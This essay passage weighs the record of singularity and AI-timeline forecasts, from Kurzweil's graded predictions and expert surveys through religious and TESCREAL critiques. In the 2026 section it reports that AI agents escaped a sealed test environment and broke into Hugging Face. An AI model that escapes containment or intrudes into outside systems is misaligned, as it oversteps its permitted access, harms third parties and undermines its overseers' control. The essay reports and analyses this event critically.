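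### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he later counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that they were only a year or two off. His admirers often repeat the combined figure of 86 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade each prediction in the same chapter as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the results as a case study. The volunteers rated more than half of the predictions true or weakly true, which is respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead but far below 86 per cent.

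Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements of 105 predictions. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, they called 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on 10 per cent. Many of Kurzweil's errors were about virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes, and fully convincing artificial touch to be widely available.

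Kurzweil and Armstrong reached different totals for 2009 partly because they divided the text into predictions differently, as a commenter noted under *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report of the results. If a passage makes four claims and three come true, someone who scores each claim separately gives it 75 per cent, someone who scores the whole passage might call it weakly true, and a strict reader calls it false. One strict reader of the 2009 list put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 per cent.

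The same commenter pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009. He counted this as correct because people carried phones in shirt pockets and clipped small music players to their clothes. Some predictions have no clear meaning. Prediction 85 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* is that an issue is "complicated" by the time employees spend learning, and a volunteer would struggle to say what could make it false.

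Even an agreed accuracy score would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu's *Futurist predictions* scored several well-known forecasters, giving Kurzweil 7 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. Luu explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make bad ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* similarly complains that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often not very original.

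By the volunteers' scores, Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. This is unsurprising, since errors in forecasts of technology prices also grow over longer periods. Most of his mistakes for 2019 involved technologies that arrived later than he said or not at all.

As of late 2026, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029. He has bet $20,000 on it against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. To win, he needs a computer to pass for human in two-hour interviews with expert judges. AI is much closer to doing this than most people in 1999 expected. The other half of the 2029 forecast, that scientists will have reverse-engineered the human brain, looks very unlikely. In 2024 neuroscientists completed a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Kurzweil predicted that human-level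 AI would come from copying the brain, but if it arrives by 2029, it will probably have come another way.

### Good, Vinge and their lifetimes

Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. His forecast allowed for a substantial chance of being wrong, so this miss alone does not show that he was overconfident. Others expressed less doubt. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Moravec, who was confident in 1988 that there would be humanlike computers by around 2010. An error rate can't be calculated from a collection of failures, but the collection does show that leading researchers have been wrong by decades.

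In March 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that has now passed. His wider window, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. He expected hardware performance to level off if there was no singularity, but so far neither has happened. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the early 2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and computing power kept growing.

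Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found no sign that predictions of human-level AI cluster just before the forecaster's expected death. Critics have long suspected futurists of predicting events just within their own lifetimes, a pattern named the Maes–Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The paper used a database of 95 dated predictions and compared each date with the year the forecaster could expect to die, assuming a life of about 80 years. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil made forecasts that extend into their eighties (Good would have been 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge 86 at the end of 2030, and Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029), but three selected cases cannot show that forecasters in general follow the pattern.

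They did find that more than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check it. If forecasters in every decade put AI the same number of years away, their dates contain little information about it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read a column as marking experts when it recorded one of the methods people used to make their predictions. They agreed this was a mistake, so the study doesn't show that expertise is useless for these predictions.

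### Forecasts that were too slow

People who doubt that AI will progress quickly also make mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

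Some forecasts of when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions, were too cautious, and others were too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less. If the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, it came about fourteen years before the survey's 2040 deadline. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin thought it 60 per cent likely that one of OpenAI's models would solve such a problem in 2025, less than a year before the announcement. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the same list marks as mostly false.

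Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that forecasters somewhat overestimated that year's benchmark results, but not by enough to change most of their minds. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. Accuracy on one year of benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts will be right.

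The failure of some sceptical predictions gives little support to the singularity. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Winning at chess required less than Hofstadter thought, so he underestimated chess programs. An Olympiad medal may be similar, since experts in 2022 could have been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and still right about how difficult other intellectual work would be for it.

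### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that a small group of forecasters, now called the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The dates come partly from an assumed super-exponential curve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028. Some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s.

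The scenario includes many numerical predictions, so the AI Futures Project could grade its own forecast. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures in 2025 went at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario puts 26 months away would take 40 months. Forecasters who grade their own work may be lenient, as Kurzweil's example shows, but here they reported that their predictions had been too fast.

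Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is so good that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
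| December 2025 | Kokotajlo says "around 2030"; the group's model puts superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported the delay announced in December 2025. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

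The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the report to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. These forecasters are known for expecting AI to arrive early, yet in August even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent.

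This result does not invalidate the earlier grade of 65 per cent, which averages many numbers for 2025, because this comparison uses a single, very uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several extrapolations, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But several of these start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own data, so those could all be wrong for the same reason.

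Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move closer but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasters have moved in the wrong direction. He compares their curves with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

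Forecasts should change with the evidence, but the group moved its dates out by about two years and back again within twenty months, so further changes of that size are likely. Other dated forecasts can be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's forecast coming true at about 6 per cent. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, four open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which Kurzweil's graders could not do.

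### What surveys of experts find

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which forecasters to quote. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest survey ran in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

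Two other sources are more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, a project it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later.

| Source | Forecasters | Date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
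| AI Impacts | AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 2050 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 users | July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 users | July 2026 | First "general" AI | October 2032 |

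The institute's date applies only if the event happens before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. Superforecasters said 2047. The institute's definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus uses particular tests, requiring the weaker system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger system must also assemble a model car. None of the five questions is about an intelligence explosion.

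In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest change, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, followed the release of ChatGPT, though AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six at that point.

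The questions closest to the singularity are in the earlier surveys. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent thought it 80 per cent likely that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within 30 years of machines being able to do every task. Another question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a small majority rated this argument's chance of being broadly correct as "about even" or higher. Most researchers therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously, but these results do not show that most expect one.

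Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies, who know more about unreleased systems but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

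The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, 21 per cent expected this within two years, and 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years. The researchers disagree about whether AI can already do this as well as when it will, probably because they define recursive self-improvement differently.

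### How wording changes the answers

The 56 years between AI Impacts' two medians come from the wording of the questions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the questions, so no one had to reconcile the two answers. The gap was 105 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The size of the gap shows that many respondents do not have a settled forecast.

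Small differences in question format also affect the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event becomes 50 per cent likely, and others for its probability by a given year. The second format tends to produce later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 study of how the public estimates the risk of human extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other unlikely events.

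*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that panel members estimated what percentage of the panel would describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each outcome. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute initially reported as a 23 per cent chance. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could also answer 23 per cent if they expect that share of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

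### What agreement among experts can establish

Expert agreement is good evidence when experts have made many similar forecasts and learned from the results, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has had such practice forecasting an intelligence explosion. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the experts rely on the same information or influence each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that people who foresee extreme risks from AI form a small community, and that two of its most prominent members, Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other. Many of them revised their forecast dates within days of the same report, whose most important evidence is still secret.

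Surveys have a broader base, but they may leave out the best-informed people. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. The researchers surveyed also disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites the December 2024 answers on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. A quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. He concludes that a field this divided gives outsiders no consensus to follow. He is right that there is no consensus on an exact probability, but the surveys still show that more than a few eccentrics take these outcomes seriously.

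Forecasters' records would be easier to judge if their forecasts included probabilities. In November 2026, Christiano warned, as quoted in Mother Jones, of a "reasonable chance" that within six months an AI disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. If neither has happened by May 2027, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was, because he could have meant 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

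## Studies of the singularity as a belief

Vague forecasts of the singularity are hard to score, but historians, scholars of religion and critics of the technology industry have studied where belief in it comes from and why its supporters are often so confident.

### Apocalyptic AI

In a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*, and a later book of the same name, the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared in detail popular science books about robotics and AI, above all those by Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In these apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, a visionary learns that God will soon replace the present world. Geraci describes the popular science books as promising a "fantastic paradise in which robotics and AI improve mankind and the world" (quoted in Thelot, 2026, *The AI Apocalypse*).

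Geraci argues that both groups of texts divide the world into two opposed sides and express a sense of not belonging in it. Both then promise a new world whose inhabitants will have new bodies. The table lists these parallels and what is supposed to guarantee the outcome.

| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec's and Kurzweil's books |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed sides | Good and evil | Mind and body, or machine and biology |
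| Alienation | Life under unjust rulers | Life in a slow, mortal body |
| New world | God's kingdom | Virtual worlds and a universe full of computation |
| New bodies | Resurrected bodies that do not decay | Minds copied into machines |
| Guarantee | God | Evolution and accelerating technology |

The parallel is closest for new bodies, because Kurzweil hopes to bring back the dead. The science writer Adam Becker describes the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*. Kurzweil's father died in 1970, and Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and memories that tiny robots collect from the brains of people who knew his father, producing a program that talks like him. Kurzweil accepts that people could deny the program would be his father, but he thinks it would be more like his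 father than the man himself would be if he were still alive.

The parallels in the first two rows are looser. The ancient writers expected God to judge the wicked, whereas Kurzweil mainly complains that neurons are slow and bodies wear out. The comparison also fits other authors much less well. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he did not promise people new bodies in his 1965 paper.

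Geraci's comparison would be stronger with a control group. Many secular forecasts, such as Marx's forecast of revolution, also describe a bad present, a crisis and a transformed world. To show that the AI books owe their structure to religion, we would need to know whether they resemble religious apocalypses more closely than these other forecasts do.

The political scientist Henry Farrell prefers a comparison with alchemy. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of Becker's book, he notes that Renaissance alchemists also sought endless wealth and life, and that the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered public money on them. The comparison helps explain how a promise can attract rulers long before anyone can keep it. It is less useful for predicting failure, because physicists eventually turned one element into another, using nuclear reactions unknown to the alchemists.

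### From "if" to "when"

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises the reasoning more than the imagery. In *If and Then*, a 2007 paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, he described a pattern in writing about future technology. An author says that *if* some technology becomes possible, *then* society will face serious consequences and must prepare for them now. By the end of the sentence, the reader is assuming that the technology will become possible.

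In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) similarly accuses singularitarians of skipping uncertain steps. He writes that while chip makers wondered nervously whether nanotechnology could keep Moore's law going, singularitarians assumed it would and then applied the same growth curve to biotechnology and the cognitive sciences.

Nordmann's main example is the brain–machine interface, a device that lets people control a computer with brain signals. People could send two bits per minute this way in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that it would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate so hard that the method was far more tedious than speaking, and that removing this limit would require much better knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

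The two data points are consistent with almost any forecast. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have matched speech by about 2013, but if it had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about four words a minute in 2020. In 2023 two teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, but engineers partly got around Nordmann's limit by decoding the signals for attempted speech instead of trying to read thoughts.

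Nordmann's criticism applies better to Kurzweil's confident dates than to the argument of Chalmers, who lists his premises and the things that could defeat it. Preparing for an event that may never happen is also sensible if the event would be bad enough, as with fire insurance, but its probability still matters. If a forecast needs five steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 33 per cent.

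Nordmann also doubts that progress has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen much less change. But child mortality in Britain fell by nearly 80 per cent again between 1960 and 2008, from about 27 deaths per thousand children to about six, although this saved far fewer lives per thousand than the earlier fall. His comparison has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart of milestones, because the result depends on what the author chooses to count.

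Nordmann's explanation of why experts rarely object is more original. A physiologist would challenge an extravagant claim about physiology but has to trust an electronics engineer about chips, and the engineer has to trust the physiologist. When they apply for funding together, each wants to believe that the other's work will make their own more valuable. This could explain how a group of careful specialists ends up supporting a forecast that none of them could defend alone. Nordmann gives no data on how often this happens.

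Farrell makes a related complaint in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*. He argues that writers on the singularity start from a future in which people either master the machines or lose to them, and interpret the present only as a path to one of those outcomes. This makes other concerns seem to hardly matter. He cites *AI 2027* as a fine example of the genre, and objects that nobody can see the future of AI. He is right that a vivid scenario can make one path look inevitable, but *AI 2027* also contains numerical predictions, which its creators have since graded.

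*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the debate over whether human-level AI would transform society is mostly a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change. It describes this disagreement as subjective and having little to do with the technology itself. This fits the dispute over ancient economic growth, where the data are too poor to settle the question. It fits recent arguments about AI research less well, since METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to revise their predicted dates within days.

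### Horgan on Kurzweil and the brain

The science journalist John Horgan compared Kurzweil's claims with the results of the sciences they depend on. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he quotes Kurzweil's argument that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears. Kurzweil reasons that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only about 50 million bytes, a level of complexity that engineers can handle.

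Horgan replies that neuroscientists and geneticists had found more and more complexity over the previous decade or two. The first draft of the human genome had produced few medical benefits after ten years, and geneticists were almost back at the beginning in their search for the causes of common diseases. Attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed.

Kurzweil's figure may be a fair estimate of the length of the instructions, but short instructions can produce something very hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody can derive perfect play from them. To get from a genome to a brain, a researcher would also need to know how proteins fold and how cells affect one another as they grow. The brain then learns from years of experience. Horgan's comparison is therefore good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that scientists would soon reverse-engineer the brain. It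 is much weaker evidence against machine intelligence, because AI companies have made progress without a detailed copy of the brain.

Horgan also calls the singularity a cult and wonders whether Kurzweil still believes in it or is just selling books, lectures and health supplements. These remarks add nothing to Horgan's scientific argument. He has a better answer for people who cite the idea's famous supporters, writing that he knows intelligent, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

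### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a political account of the belief. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern movement that hopes to spread intelligence through the universe. The Rationalists are a community that formed largely around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future.

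In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and that they still share leaders and goals. They argue that these ideologies drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence. Some members promise utopia and others warn of extinction, but both, they say, present the technology as so important that harms to people today seem minor. Gebru and Torres add that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for.

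Parts of this history are well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later influenced longtermism. Yudkowsky took part in Extropian discussions before he became a leading Rationalist.

Critics dispute that these connections make one movement. Ozy Brennan wrote in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalist website LessWrong, said that he had never met a cosmist, though he was supposedly close to them. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the account a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with contradictory principles. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers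 it highly polemical and says that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, the Scottish futurist David Wood compares the label to the stereotype that all Scots are mean with money because some are. The comparison is fair to effective altruists who mainly want to help poor people and have little interest in superintelligence. But it does not rebut the narrower claim that a small, connected group has had great influence on AI companies, which could be true even if most effective altruists had never heard of cosmism.

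The account also doesn't fully explain what the bundle's supposed members do. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, while other people in the bundle run those companies. A shared history can explain why both sides take the possibility so seriously, but not why they draw opposite conclusions. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that history, because an engineer could accept that a general-purpose AI is too broad to test properly without holding any view about where these beliefs came from.

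### The claims of 2026

Altman said on a podcast in late July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added that "this is the moment", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about this incident and other recent advances.

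Altman uses "singularity" to mean a gradual acceleration. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a transformation in which each new AI ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that this usage lets people count every new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Altman's statements are also in tension, because if progress follows one smooth exponential curve, nothing on the curve makes July 2026 "the moment" any more than July 2016.

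Musk did not say which meaning of "singularity" he intended. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, when he said that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* His phrase places the singularity in the future and suggests a steep climb to reach it, but does not indicate how far away it is. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

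Bostrom used yet another meaning, comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which someone could cross without noticing but never return from. In this sense, someone living through the singularity might not know whether it had begun. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because the systems do not keep learning.

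In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tests the announcements against several definitions. He complains that none of the executives defined the word, and notes that Musk had been saying much the same since at least January. If the singularity means technology beyond human control, he argues, we have not reached it, because people can still switch AI off. A person at OpenAI started the test that led to the break-in, which Marcus says the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented. If the singularity means that people merge with AI, that clearly has not happened. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet he had made about AI's abilities, and by his count AI could do no more than two.

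These are good replies to a claim that the singularity has already happened. Marcus also points out that companies are rehiring people after boasting that AI would replace them. This is evidence against an immediate economic transformation, but weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up research inside a few laboratories. Marcus thinks Hassabis's "foothills" is a safer description, and doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity.

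In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the university, write that in Vinge's singularity machines exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They find neither feature in today's AI. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. AI can help generate training data or write code, but people still start each round of training.

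This refutes the idea that a running model is rewriting itself, but it does not rule out recursive self-improvement from one generation of models to the next. Neither Good's argument nor the recent economic models require a machine to change itself while it works, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic concerns the slower self-improvement between generations.

Riemer and Peter also reject the comparison with human intelligence. They argue that people have bodies, needs and goals of their own, and that AI far exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that any child can do. Because there is no single scale of intelligence, they write, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. They attribute the appeal of the singularity story partly to "anthropomorphic seduction": because AI talks like us, we assume it has a mind, and a security failure can then sound like the AI waking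 up. Their objection is strong against any forecast that treats intelligence as one number, but weaker against Chalmers's narrower argument about a single ability, such as programming.

By November, at least one executive, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, was describing something closer to an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of them. Unlike Altman and Musk, he was describing something that might still not happen.

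### Faith, forecasts and the origin of beliefs

Singularitarians have long known that their belief is compared with religion. In an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which Becker quotes, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events was rising alongside "objective evidence" of a singularity as the year 2000 approached. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not of faith, and that he began studying technological trends to time his inventions. But in the same book he told Bill Gates that we need a new religion, because the main role of the old ones had been to rationalise death.

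In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Muehlhauser addresses atheists and sceptics and endorses their usual rules, including that claims should be falsifiable and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He says he takes machine superintelligence seriously mainly because of his understanding of rationality. Many current forecasters also explain what would cause the changes they expect. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano argues that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two because it is starting to automate AI research, as it has already started to automate mathematics. He may be wrong, but people who doubt him can examine that mechanism.

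Religious language does not always indicate religious reasoning. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that accepting the coming "machine god" only after it had solved a famous mathematical problem was like accepting Jesus after his return to earth. Aaronson was joking about people who wait too long to respond to evidence. By contrast, Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, reads Musk's statement that money won't matter in 2036 as a religious vision instead of an economic prediction. This reading may explain why Musk finds the idea attractive, but the statement is still a prediction that will prove false if people care about money in 2036.

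The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun in a tiny, dense state, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Lemaître's religion was not evidence for or against the theory, and measurements of radiation left over from the early universe later persuaded nearly all of them.

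The origins of a belief matter when we rely on someone's word for it. If Kurzweil would have believed in the singularity whatever the data showed, because he wanted his father back, his confidence is not evidence that it will happen. The same applies to an executive whose company gains from announcing the singularity. Such motives are a reason to give less weight to these people's opinions, and to surveys full of people with similar motives, but not to a price series or a benchmark result that others can check.

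Eden names the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors among those who view the singularity as a religious idea. In one of the harshest academic criticisms of the singularity, they argued in 2012 that its believers had neither a sound proof nor enough empirical evidence, and therefore believed on faith. They did not conclude that the singularity would never happen, and better evidence could answer their criticism.

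The religious comparison helps explain the idea's appeal and vocabulary, and Nordmann's account of experts who trust one another may explain some of the confidence in it. Gebru and Torres help explain how the idea reached people with the money to act on it. But the same hopes and social ties could exist whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming, so we cannot use them to judge whether one is.

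In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) applies this lesson to three predictions for the next few years: that AI will automate AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. He is sceptical because changes on this scale are extremely rare. But he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who make these predictions as charlatans, because they have persuasive arguments, supporting trends and, on AI's abilities, often a better forecasting record than their critics.

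According to Williams, believers in the singularity are right about the direction of change, and the best sceptical arguments show at most that they are wrong about its speed and scale. That is a good reason not to ignore them. But it supports belief in a singularity less than it seems to, because speed and scale are what distinguish a singularity from a long period of ordinary technological progress.

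## How to tell a trend extrapolation from a speculation

The common criticism that singularity forecasts are unscientific is too broad to assess, because predictions about technology range from next year's chip price to a date for uploading human minds. The criticism is more useful when broken into questions that apply to any forecast, including a sceptic's.

### Why falsifiability is not enough

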